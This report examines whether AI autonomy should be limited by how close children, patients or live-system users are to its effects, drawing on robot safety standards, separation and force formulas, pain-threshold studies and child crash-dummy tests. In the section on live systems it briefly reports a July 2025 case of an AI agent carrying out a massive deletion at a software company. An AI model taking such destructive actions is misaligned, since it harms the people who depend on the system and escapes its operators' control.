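# Limiting AI autonomy according to how close vulnerable people are to its effects

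## What it means to limit an AI system by who is affected

In some factories, a robot arm works near people. Sensors track the nearest worker, and the arm slows down as that worker approaches and stops if the worker keeps coming. Software has no such safeguard by default. An AI agent told to remove duplicate entries from a database will work through a hospital's patient records at the same pace and with the same commands as it would a test copy full of invented names, unless someone has designed the system to treat the two differently.

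An autonomy limit restricts an AI system's independence, speed or capability, and tightens or loosens with circumstances. This report examines the idea that the limit should sometimes depend on who may be affected, so that it is tighter when the AI's actions may affect a child, a patient, or someone who depends on the computer system the AI is changing. The idea comes from industrial robotics, where engineers have spent more than thirty years writing rules for machines that can hurt people nearby.

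### Two ways to make a robot safe near people

Speed and separation monitoring keeps a moving robot and a person from touching. Sensors track the person's position, and the controller adjusts the robot's speed or path so that it can always stop before the person reaches it. The protective separation distance is the smallest gap that still leaves the robot enough time to stop. A fast arm needs a larger gap than a slow one, so the robot slows down as a worker comes closer.

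Power and force limiting instead assumes that contact may happen in the normal course of work, so the designers keep the force and pressure of that contact below set limits through the build of the robot, its control system or both. The limits depend on the kind of contact, because a person can pull away when the robot bumps their upper arm but not when it clamps their hand against a table.

Speed and separation monitoring depends on knowing where the person is, so if the sensors miss someone, the robot continues at full speed. Power and force limiting can protect a person no sensor has detected, but the robot stays weak or slow even when nobody is there. Anyone adapting these methods to software faces the same choice under worse conditions, because a computer system has no obvious equivalent of a scanner that detects human bodies.

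### From fences to shared workspaces

Early industrial robots were large hydraulic machines with simple, unreliable controls. Manufacturers caged them and let no one near (Fryman and Matthias, 2012, *Safety of Industrial Robots*). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) made this practice a principle in the first edition of its robot safety standard, ISO 10218 (ISO, 1992). The standard called for keeping people out of the safeguarded space during automatic operation, and for removing or reducing hazards when someone had to go in, for example to program the machine. It also defined "reduced speed" as a speed that leaves people enough time to get away from the robot or stop it. Because this definition is based on time rather than distance, it is one of the easier parts of the robot rules to apply to software.

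ISO rewrote the standard in two parts, one for the robot itself (2006, revised in 2011) and one for the complete installation (2011). The 2011 texts allowed people and working robots to share a space but described the methods only briefly. Fryman worked for the American robot industry association and Matthias for the manufacturer ABB, and they thanked the ISO working group for its part in their paper. They pointed out that it was odd for the experts to be developing the practice and the standard at the same time, since a standards committee normally writes down established practice. They thought that both speed and separation monitoring and power and force limiting still needed research. The safety-grade sensors of the day could detect only whether something was inside a fixed zone, and the data on how much force a human body tolerates were "very scant".

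In February 2016, ISO published a more detailed supplement, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. It gives guidance for robots and people working in the same space, including limits for contact, and says that ISO expected the values for power and force limiting to change in later editions (ISO, 2016).

The current rules date from February 2025, when ISO published a revision of ISO 10218 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 2 absorbed most of the 2016 specification but dropped the term "collaborative robot" because, according to ISO (2025), collaboration is a property of the application, meaning the arm together with its tool, program and load. The same arm may be more dangerous when it moves a small hot metal bolt than when it moves a large box of paper tissues. Fences are optional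 under the new edition. Nelson Shea, who chaired the committee, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can be used instead.

Van der Hoeven (2025) reported in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that the United States adopted the revision as R15.06-2025, again with "collaborative application" in place of "cobot". The new edition became a harmonized standard in the European Union on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, so manufacturers who follow it are legally presumed to meet the safety requirements it covers. ISO still lists the 2016 specification as published but marks it "to be revised". Work on a successor about injury thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the project register of DIN,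 the German standards body.

The change of wording from robot to application matters for AI because one language model may answer trivia questions in one product and edit medical records in another. A safety rating for the model alone would be the same for both products, just as the term "collaborative robot" once applied to an arm regardless of what it held.

### Agents, autonomy and the people affected

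"AI agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces disagreement over the word "agent" back to the 1970s and shows that it continues among the leading companies. OpenAI's definition stresses that agents complete tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. This section uses the broad definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), in which an AI agent is a software system that contains one or more AI models and acts in some environment. A chatbot that only talks is a borderline case, but talk can also do harm, especially to a child, so this section uses the wider term "AI system" to cover both agents and chatbots.

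Autonomy is how far an AI system acts without a person's involvement. This definition is adapted from Feng and colleagues, who measure autonomy by the involvement of the user, which may be another AI agent. Under their definition, an agent that checks every step with a second agent could count as only slightly autonomous. Here it counts as highly autonomous because no person is involved.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, since developers can use the same model and tools to build an agent that asks before each action or one that never asks. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a survey of 177,000 software tools for agents, likewise treats autonomy as dependent on how developers configure the system, not on the tools it can reach. If autonomy could not be separated from skill, limiting it for one group of people would make the system worse at its job.

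An affected person is anyone an AI system's action may harm, whether or not that person is using the system. In a factory, the worker beside a robot is usually also its user, knows what it does and can press the stop button. With software, the user and the affected person are often strangers. For example, a hospital technician may instruct an agent whose actions affect a patient on another floor.

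A vulnerable person is an affected person who is more likely than a typical adult to be harmed, is harmed more severely, or is less able to notice, refuse or recover. Age and illness are familiar reasons for vulnerability, but the last condition can also apply to a healthy adult who doesn't know that an AI system is working on something they need.

### Independence, speed and capability

Reducing a system's independence means making a person take part more often, for instance by approving each command before it runs. Reducing its speed means allowing fewer actions per minute or adding a delay between a decision and its effect. Reducing its capability means making some actions impossible for the system because it lacks the tool, permission or skill. Only the first of these lowers autonomy as defined above, but "autonomy limit" is a convenient name for all three.

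An agent's independence and its capacity to do damage can vary separately. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but has only a calculator, so it is very independent and can do almost no damage. An agent with dozens of tools that consults its user before every step has little independence but could do far more damage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its glossary between autonomy (how often the agent pauses for approval) and "action space" (what it can reach).

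*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses a different division. It separates autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes research on limiting each. A robotic lawn mower has a lot of autonomy but little generality or intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has high intelligence in one narrow field but no autonomy or generality. This report groups generality and intelligence under capability. The agenda counts sandboxing, the practice of confining an agent to a closed environment, as a limit on autonomy. This report also places it under capability, because an agent in a sandbox can still act without asking anyone, but its actions reach less of the world.

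Speed is not one of the three properties in the Singapore agenda, although it is central to the robot rules. For agents that move physical equipment by running scientific instruments, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends limits on velocity, acceleration and the rate of commands. These limits should be in the instrument's firmware or control software wherever possible, because a model may misread or misapply an instruction in its prompt. The case for limiting speed is weaker for agents that only handle data. Slowing an agent gives people time to step in, but this helps only if somebody is watching and the harm builds up over many steps. Even a slow agent can delete an entire database that people rely on with a single command.

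Robotics has a rough counterpart for each kind of reduction. Of the two methods above, speed and separation monitoring reduces speed, while power and force limiting reduces capability. The 2011 standard also included hand guiding, which removes the robot's independence by letting it move only while a worker deliberately operates a control. ISO does not draw this analogy itself.

### Minors, patients and live systems

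Minors are the case most like the robot in one respect, because the child is usually the one typing and so is in direct contact with the system. Recognizing the child is harder, though. A scanner can detect a body two meters away, but a chatbot has to infer age from text, which is an uncertain guide. Casper and colleagues list monitoring to identify vulnerable users among their research priorities and ask for methods with few false alarms.

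Patients are often easy to recognize, because a medical system generally has a record that identifies them. It is harder to decide how much independence the system's performance justifies. Medicine already answers such questions by extending a treatment step by step as evidence comes in, and Casper and colleagues recommend the same cautious rollout for AI products that may affect mental health.

A live system is a computer system that real people currently depend on, as opposed to a test or staging copy. It belongs alongside children and patients because an agent acting on it can harm people the agent cannot see. The agent sees only table names, file paths and error messages, which can be identical in the live system and the copy. The people affected cannot see the agent either. A worker can see a robot arm coming and step back, but someone whose prescription record an agent is about to overwrite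 gets no warning and has no way to stop it. For as long as that lasts, even a healthy adult meets the last condition in the definition of a vulnerable person. As an example of harm that users had not anticipated, Casper and colleagues cite a July 2025 case in which an AI agent carried out a massive deletion at a software company.

Whether a system is live is only a proxy for whether someone could get hurt. A live recipe-sharing website can go down for an hour without much harm, while a test copy filled with real patient data can leak that data. A limit based only on the "live" label would be too strict for the recipe website and too lax for the test copy.

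### A proposal, and what could support it

There is no established standard for limiting AI systems in general by how close vulnerable people are to the effects. Extending the rules for robots to other AI systems is a proposal, and ISO itself suggests only, in its 2016 specification, that the safety principles "can be useful to other areas of robotics". The robot rules also leave out most of the people at issue. Part 2 of the 2025 standard covers workplaces where the people allowed in are working adults, and ISO excludes medical uses, healthcare, consumer products and any setting to which the public has access. The contact limits therefore cannot simply be applied to children or patients even for robots, let alone for software. The method might carry over, which is to decide how much harm is tolerable, work out how long the machine takes to stop, and restrict it accordingly.

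The evidence on whether such limits would work varies in strength. Injury measurements and sensor tests show how well the original rules protect human bodies, but they provide no direct evidence about databases or conversations. Controlled experiments can isolate one safeguard, such as human approval, and measure how many bad actions it stops, usually in simplified settings. Tests of consumer products are closer to real use. They can reveal missed detections, where the system affects a vulnerable person without applying the stricter limit, and false restrictions, where it applies the stricter limit when no vulnerable person is affected. Medical trials that increase a system's independence in stages come closest to testing the idea directly, but only within one field.

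Incident reports show that a given failure can happen, but not how often, because nobody counts the days without incidents. Surveys and usage records provide evidence about evasion, meaning any way a user, an operator, an attacker or the AI system itself gets around a limit that should apply. Usage records are better for learning how often people do this, and surveys are better for learning why.

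## How safe distance, speed and force are calculated for robots

Robot engineers apply the two methods using two short formulas. One gives the minimum distance a robot must keep from a person, and the other gives the maximum speed at which it may hit someone. Both use school-level physics, and most disputes about them concern the values entered into them.

### The smallest safe gap

The protective separation distance, written $S_p$, has to cover everything that can shrink the gap between the moment a sensor detects a person and the moment the robot stands still. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification:

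$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes. $S_r$ is the distance the robot covers during its reaction time, and $S_s$ is the distance it covers while braking. $C$ allows for how far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are margins for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

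Designers may use the person's measured speed or assume a constant 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. If the robot takes time $T_r$ to react and $T_s$ to stop, a person moving at 1.6 m/s covers $S_h = 1.6\,(T_r + T_s)$ in that time. A robot moving at speed $v_r$ covers $S_r = v_r T_r$ before it brakes. If it then slows steadily, its average speed while braking is $v_r / 2$, so it covers another $S_s = v_r T_s / 2$ before it stops.

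Suppose a robot moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and takes another 0.4 s to stop, and the three margins add up to 0.15 m. At 0.5 m/s, the same brakes would stop it in 0.2 s. These example values do not come from the standard.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks toward the robot ($S_h$) | 0.80 m | 0.48 m |
| Robot moves before braking ($S_r$) | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
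| Robot moves while braking ($S_s$) | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
| Margins ($C + Z_d + Z_r$) | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Smallest safe gap ($S_p$) | 1.25 m | 0.73 m |

A slower robot may therefore work closer to people. Most of the reduction in the required gap (0.32 m of the 0.52 m) comes from the person's movement, because a robot that stops sooner leaves the person less time to walk into it. With these brakes, the required gap in meters is $0.31 + 0.74v + 0.2v^2$ for a robot speed of $v$ m/s. If someone is 1.0 m away, the robot can move at no more than about 0.77 m/s. Even a robot that barely moves needs a gap of 0.31 m, which only faster reactions or smaller margins can reduce.

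The factory cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a simpler rule. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while the warning field is empty, slows in proportion to how far someone has crossed it, and stops when that person enters the protective field. In the example above, with the outer boundary at 1.25 m and the inner one at 0.31 m, this straight-line rule would be slightly stricter than the formula. At 0.78 m, halfway between the boundaries, it would limit the robot to 0.5 m/s, a speed the formula already allows at 0.73 m.

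A controller that checks only the current distance can still let the robot get too close. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that the gap may become much smaller during braking. The paper's controller instead predicts the smallest gap over the whole stop, assuming that the robot keeps a constant speed during the reaction time and then brakes steadily.

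A distance that engineers calculated when they installed a robot may no longer be safe a year later. Heat, heavier loads, wear and dirty sensors can all change how soon a robot reacts or stops, according to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026). The paper's example uses the same walking and robot speeds as above, but with a 0.2 s reaction time, weaker brakes and margins of 0.33 m. The required gap is then 1.90 m, so a measured gap of 2.0 m leaves 0.10 m to spare. Under the worse operating conditions the paper also considers, 2.0 m is about 0.86 m too short.

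### How reliable the safety functions must be

A correctly calculated distance protects people only if the scanner and brakes work. Engineers grade safety functions by performance level, from a to e, under ISO 13849-1, a general machine-safety standard. Each level covers a range of probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour. Level b means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours on average, and level d means fewer than one in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running.

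The 2011 robot rules generally required level d for safety-related controls, and a design in which a single fault would not disable the safety function. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that under the 2025 edition most robots still need level d, but a new class of weak robots needs only level b. A robot in this class has a mass of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N and moves no faster than 250 mm/s. The required reliability of a robot's safeguards therefore already depends on how much harm the robot could do.

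The level also varies with the function. IBF Solutions lists a default of level d for the protective stop, which a safety device such as a scanner triggers, but only level c for the emergency stop. This is probably because people near the robot depend on the protective stop all day, while a person presses the emergency stop when something else has already gone wrong. Experts disagree about how binding these levels are. Hartmann and colleagues describe the table of minimum levels as a mandatory annex. In the IBF article, Matthias Umbreit, who sits on ISO's robotics committee, calls it informative and says designers may depart from the defaults if they do a fuller risk assessment.

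When a robot system relies on software to find people, the distance formula must use the software's longest possible running time, not its average, and must allow for hardware faults, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, a paper on a safety framework for people and robots that share a workspace. The paper leaves out the braking distance $S_s$ because its framework aims to keep the robot from having to stop. In the example above, this would shorten the gap by 0.20 m, which the robot would need if it did have to stop.

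In a humanoid robot, one unproven part can limit the safety level claimed for the whole system. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot behind a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone breaks one. Established methods can assess the curtain and its controller, which the designers aim to bring to level e. They do not claim that level for the whole system, because the robot's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, and nobody has certified that part. A humanoid can also walk toward the curtain, which adds its speed to the person's.

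### How fast a robot may hit someone

Power and force limiting calculates a robot's speed limit from the largest force that a part of the body may receive. The force limits come from tests of when pressure begins to hurt healthy adults. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reconstructs the calculation step by step.

The model reduces a collision to two masses and a spring. The robot is a mass $m_R$ moving at speed $v$, the body part is a mass $m_H$ at rest, and the soft tissue between them is a spring of stiffness $k$. On contact the spring compresses, which slows the robot and pushes the body part along. The force peaks when both move at the same speed, $v_*$. Momentum does not change during the collision, so

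$$m_R v = (m_R + m_H)\,v_*$$

The robot's kinetic energy before contact is $\frac{1}{2}m_R v^2$. At the moment of greatest compression, robot and body part together have $\frac{1}{2}(m_R + m_H)v_*^2$. The spring holds the difference, which simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

The quantity $\mu$ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring under a force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal at the highest permitted force gives the speed limit:

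$$\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k} = \frac{1}{2}\mu v_{\max}^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for a blow to the chest: a mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a sustained force of at most 140 N. The specification doubles the force limit to 280 N for brief contact. With an example robot mass of 10 kg, the reduced mass is 10 × 40 / 50 = 8 kg, and the speed limit is 280 / √(8 × 25,000) = 0.63 m/s. At that speed, the model's spring compresses by about 11 mm and stores 1.6 joules. Halving the force limit to 140 N also halves the speed limit, to 0.31 m/s.

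The limit for the face is much stricter, at 65 N, and the specification does not double it for brief contact. With the face values in the same table, the 10 kg robot could move at only 0.14 m/s. The safe speed therefore depends heavily on which part of the body the robot might hit.

The specification also limits pressure, because force alone does not describe a blow from a sharp tool. Multiplying the pressure limit by the contact area gives a force that can be used in the same formula. Zanella and colleagues conclude that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the permitted speed. This can only hold while the pressure limit is stricter than the force limits, which still apply. IBF Solutions notes that the force limits usually matter for contact over a large area.

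### Brief contact, clamping and a disputed definition

For most of the body, the force limit is doubled only for the first half second of contact, because tissue tolerates a short blow better than a long squeeze. On the back of the hand, the limit is 280 N during that time and 140 N afterwards, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022).

The specification defines its two types of contact inconsistently. It first defines "transient" contact as contact in which the body part can move away, and "quasi-static" contact as contact in which the robot can clamp it. Later in the document, the definitions also involve duration, as Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*. Many modern robots back off as soon as they detect a collision. If such a robot pins a hand against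 a table and releases it after a fifth of a second, the contact is clamped but brief, so it fits neither of the later definitions.

Kirschner and colleagues calculated how this ambiguity affects the speed limits for four commercial robots. For the UR10e, an arm made by Universal Robots, the limit is 1.25 m/s if an engineer treats the pinned hand as free to move, but 0.28 m/s if the engineer treats it as immovable. The researchers did not test the higher speeds on the hand because they expected forces above 500 N, the most their measuring device could take.

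Even at the speed the cautious reading allowed for the Techman TM5, the device recorded up to 427 N, above the limit of 280 N. For a person's back, however, the model mostly predicted more force than the device measured, so it would slow robots down unnecessarily. Kirschner and colleagues concluded that engineers should measure the forces in clamped impacts rather than calculate them with the formula. They also proposed separate terms for whether a person can move away and for how long the force lasts.

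Zanella and colleagues would keep the formula but change one input for clamped body parts. A pinned hand cannot recoil, so its mass is effectively infinite and the reduced mass equals the robot's mass. The correction makes little difference for the chest, which is already heavy. With the 10 kg robot and the sustained limit of 140 N, the permitted speed falls from 0.31 to 0.28 m/s. For a hand, which has a mass of 0.6 kg in the specification, it falls from 0.68 to 0.16 m/s. Halving the force limit without correcting the mass would let the robot move about four times too fast toward a pinned hand.

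The 2025 edition kept the contact limits unchanged. In *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* (October 2026), Zanella and colleagues wrote that both ISO documents still contain ambiguities that can lead people to underestimate a hazard.

### Objections to the collision model

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, criticise the speed limit as "severely conservative", partly because the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues answer this point well. The force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, before the two can bounce apart, so the limit is the same whether or not they do.

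Their answer holds only within the simplified model, however. Unlike an ideal spring, real tissue absorbs some of the energy and can stiffen as it compresses. The model also assumes a single head-on contact, with no friction, sideways force or second collision. It therefore leaves out cases where a heavy robot keeps moving after the first impact and pushes the person into something else.

It also does not cover contact that is meant to last. When a robot guides a patient's arm through an exercise, the risk depends on how long the force lasts, how tired the tissue is and whether it has time to recover. Zanella and colleagues note that a limit on speed before impact cannot account for these factors. For patients, this gap may matter more than the details of the spring, because they are the most likely to be in prolonged contact with a robot.

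The robot's mass is also hard to estimate. The specification's formula is half the mass of the moving parts plus the load. But the mass a person feels in a collision depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, just as a door is easier to stop at its handle than near its hinge. The formula often overestimates this mass, but in some postures it underestimates it and allows the robot to move too fast. Researchers also get different results from the formula. For the UR10e, Kirschner and colleagues arrived at 10.87 kg, while the soft-skin study put the moving parts at about 30 kg, which gives 15 kg.

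Zanella and colleagues prefer to calculate the mass for each posture. This is more accurate, but one of the tests by Kirschner and colleagues suggests that it can make people less safe when the rest of the model is wrong. For a robot made by Franka Emika, the posture-specific mass was 2.9 kg instead of 5.54 kg, which raised the permitted speed toward a pinned hand from 0.40 to 0.55 m/s. The highest measured force rose from 289 N to 413 N, both above the 280 N limit. The cruder estimate had compensated for errors elsewhere in the model, such as leaving out how quickly the robot senses contact and brakes. Removing one cautious assumption is safe only if the remaining assumptions are cautious enough without it.

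The limits leave some margin before injury because they are based on pain, which starts at lower forces. A robot that exceeds its limit may therefore hurt someone without injuring them. The size of that margin is uncertain, since data on mild injuries are scarce.

### What caution costs

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much each cautious assumption reduces the speed of a Franka robot arm with no tool or load. The figures below are in meters per second, with the reduced speeds calculated from the percentages in their paper.

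| Part of the body | Mass known for each posture, no clamping | Standard mass, no clamping | Standard mass, clamping possible | As before, but body part unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 1.55 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 | 1.99 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Face | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last column is the same in every row because a robot that cannot detect which body part it might hit has to treat every collision as a blow to the face. For the chest, not knowing the body part cuts the permitted speed to about a quarter, on top of the other reductions. Altogether, the arm moves at less than a tenth of the speed it could with full information. These are calculations for a single robot, and the forces Kirschner and colleagues measured sometimes differed from the model's predictions by more than 100 N. The table is therefore a better guide to how much each assumption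 slows the robot, relative to the others, than to which speeds are safe.

Engineers can recover some of this speed by making the arm lighter. Halving the robot's mass to 5 kg in the chest example would raise the limit from 0.63 to 0.84 m/s. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi get a similar effect from software that makes the arm yield to a push as if it weighed less, although their results come from simulations, not measured collisions.

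Measuring a safe speed instead of calculating it takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours for one contact point on one part of the body. Three contact points and two body parts would take more than five hours, and the work starts again whenever someone changes the robot's cell. The 2025 edition makes measurement of contact forces and pressures mandatory, and Hartmann and colleagues expect the added expense to discourage companies from using collaborative robots where they don't strictly need them.

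Keeping a distance can slow production less. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a system recalculated the protective separation distance ten times a second. The safety zone around each section of the robot's arm grew as the robot sped up. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety interventions. A more conventional system that adjusted speed according to distance lost more time. The 11% figure comes from one installation, and a busier workplace would presumably trigger more slowdowns.

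Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest saving time by adjusting a robot's safe distance to what is approaching. Ordinary scanners can't tell a self-driving cart from a person, so the robot slows down for both. A thermal camera could distinguish them, and the robot could let the cart come closer before slowing down, since hitting it would cost only money. Their proposal is one of the few in robotics to vary the limit according to who or what might be harmed. It also adds a new risk, because a robot that mistakes a person for a cart will let them come too close before it slows down.

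## Tests of injury limits and of robots' ability to detect people

The limits on how hard a robot may hit someone depend on when contact begins to hurt, so researchers press or strike volunteers until they report pain. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* that measuring mild injuries directly would raise ethical problems.

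### When contact begins to hurt

The best-known measurements come from the University of Mainz in Germany, where researchers slowly pressed a metal block, 14 mm on each side, against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they reported pain. ISO took its pressure limits for clamped body parts from this study. ISO's force limits have weaker support. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes them as preliminary estimates from older literature.

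Behrens and colleagues tried to replace those estimates with measurements. They tested 112 volunteers at 28 points on the body without injuring anyone, leaving out the neck muscle because physicians feared that blows there could damage nerves. In the clamping tests, an operator turned a crank that pushed a probe into the body at about 1 mm per second. At the first slight pain, the volunteer pressed a switch that made the probe spring back. In the impact tests, a pendulum struck the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop".

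With a blunt probe, the force limits for impacts were on average 1.8 times as high as those for clamping, close to the factor of two in the ISO specification. But the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the body part. Most of the clamping limits were lower than ISO's.

Both ISO's pressure limits and the new proposals use the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, which means that three quarters of the group feel pain at or below the limit. A robot that presses as hard as the limit allows would therefore cause at least slight pain to most of the people it touches.

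Park and colleagues tested 90 Korean men aged 20 to 50 at 15 points on the body, using a motor-driven probe the same size as the Mainz block. The average threshold ranged from 65 N/cm² over a nerve in the arm to 196 N/cm² on the back of the hand. Men under 30 had lower thresholds than older men at every point, by up to a third. A dermatologist examined 4,050 photographs of the skin and found mostly dents and redness. No marks lasted until the next day.

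In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) pressed a probe against each of 29 points on the bodies of 40 men in their twenties and asked them to report when pain began and when they could bear no more. The table compares their results with the ISO limits and the proposals by Behrens and colleagues. All values are clamping forces in newtons.

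| Part of the body | ISO limit | Limit proposed by Behrens and colleagues | Pain begins, Han and colleagues | Most pain bearable, Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 111 | 413 |
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 40 | 36 | 110 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 80 | 50 | 246 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 37 | 149 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 150 | 96 | 460 |
| Thigh | 220 | 140 | 87 | 261 |

Han and colleagues suggest basing safety limits on the most pain a person can bear, because this would let robots work faster and very few of their volunteers had even minor bruises. But the margin would be thin, since the forces in the last column are three to five times those at which pain began, and Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the pain threshold. Han's volunteers were also healthy, rested young men who could stop the test at any time.

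In a later experiment at the same Korean university, Han, Park and colleagues (*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, 2024) struck 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the upper arm and thigh with a 13 kg pendulum, raising the speed from 0.8 m/s to at most 2 m/s. The 75th percentile of the pain threshold was 272 N for the upper arm and 311 N for the thigh with a rounded metal surface, and 168 N and 255 N with a narrower wedge. ISO allows 300 N and 440 N for brief contact on these body parts, whatever the shape of the surface.

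### Why the thresholds differ

For the upper arm, Behrens and colleagues found a limit of 115 N, less than half of the 272 N that the Korean team measured with the rounded surface. To explain the difference, Han and colleagues note that Behrens's team strapped the arm in place, while the Korean team left it free to swing back. The German probe was also smaller, which concentrates the force, and the German sample included women.

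The definition of pain varied too. Behrens and colleagues asked people to stop when pressure turned into slight pain. Park and colleagues asked them to stop at 4 or 5 on a ten-point scale, which they explained as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. A volunteer following the second instruction will probably wait longer to stop.

These differences cannot explain the Mainz results. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure with 11 people and the same metal block, and the Mainz 90th percentiles were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs. For the abdomen, the Mainz value was 335 N/cm² and the repeat's was 49 N/cm². Behrens and colleagues also found the Mainz abdominal value hard to reconcile with the 36 N of force that the Mainz team reported, because a pressure of 335 N/cm² on soft tissue should require roughly 335 N. The values from Park and colleagues were only about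 20% higher than the repeat's on average. The repeat's sample was small, but the result suggests that some of ISO's pressure limits are too high even for the workers they are meant to protect.

### Limits for healthy adults

None of these studies included children or frail people. Behrens and colleagues accepted only people of working age (16 to 67) and excluded anyone whose health might complicate or bias the tests. The Korean teams excluded people with various illnesses, and Han and colleagues excluded anyone with diabetes, high blood pressure or heart disease. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) notes that industrial safety standards, which cover only working adults, also assume that these adults are healthy and have learned about the risks of their workplace.

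Even among healthy adults, the right force limit depends on who is present. The statistical model by Behrens and colleagues includes the proportion of men in the workforce because women had lower pain thresholds at many points on the body. Assuming 70% men, they set a limit of about 80 N for clamping at the breastbone. With their published parameters, the model gives about 51 N for an all-female workforce and 98 N for an all-male one. A factory that hires more women would therefore need a stricter limit to give its workers the same protection.

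Adding age to such a model would not make it reliable for children. The younger Korean men had lower pain thresholds, but that pattern comes from adults between 20 and 50, so it is weak evidence of how the limit should change for a child. Pain is also a poor guide to how easily a small child's ribs or skull break. Crash tests provide more direct evidence of that.

### Crash tests with a child and an adult dummy

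Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a mobility device for people with lower-body disabilities into dummies at a Swiss crash-test centre. The device weighed 60 kg, about as much as some delivery and cleaning robots, or 133 kg with an adult dummy as a passenger. The child dummy represented a child of three to five, weighing 15 kg and standing about a metre tall. The adult dummy represented an average American man, at 81.5 kg and 1.8 m.

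A rail system drove the device at about 1.0, 1.5 or 3.1 m/s. The highest speed represents a robot and a pedestrian moving toward each other, each at a normal walking pace. The device hit the child dummy 14 times, on the head, chest or lower legs, and the adult dummy five times, always on the lower legs. The targets differed because a bumper that hits a man's shin can hit a small child's chest or face.

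The researchers estimated injury probabilities from sensors inside the dummies. "Serious" in the table means at least level 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which crash investigators use to grade injuries. A broken shin counts as moderate, which is level 2.

| Injury | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, serious head injury (133 kg device) | Very low | Very low | 14% |
| Child, serious chest injury (133 kg device) | Not significant | Not significant | 51% |
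| Child, serious chest injury (60 kg device) | Not significant | Not significant | 32% |
| Adult, broken shin (133 kg device) | 8% | 15% | 33% |

At the top speed of 3.1 m/s, the child also had a 20% risk of serious neck injury. Car-safety assessors accept a 5% risk of serious injury, and the child's risks were roughly three to ten times that. The peak force on the child's chest was about 1,270 N, more than four times what ISO allows for a brief blow to an adult worker's chest.

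Slowing down from 3.1 to 1.5 m/s removed most of the measured danger to the child from the blow itself, but did much less to reduce the danger from falls. In seven of the 14 child trials, and in one of the three adult trials in which the dummy fell, the dummy hit the concrete floor hard enough to make a serious head injury more likely than not. The paper also reports that serious head injuries may occur in 70% of cases at low speed and 66% at high speed for both dummies, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. Both sets of figures still suggest that a fall can be dangerous even after a slow collision. A lower speed might prevent some falls, but tests with dummies cannot show this because a dummy cannot step back or regain its balance.

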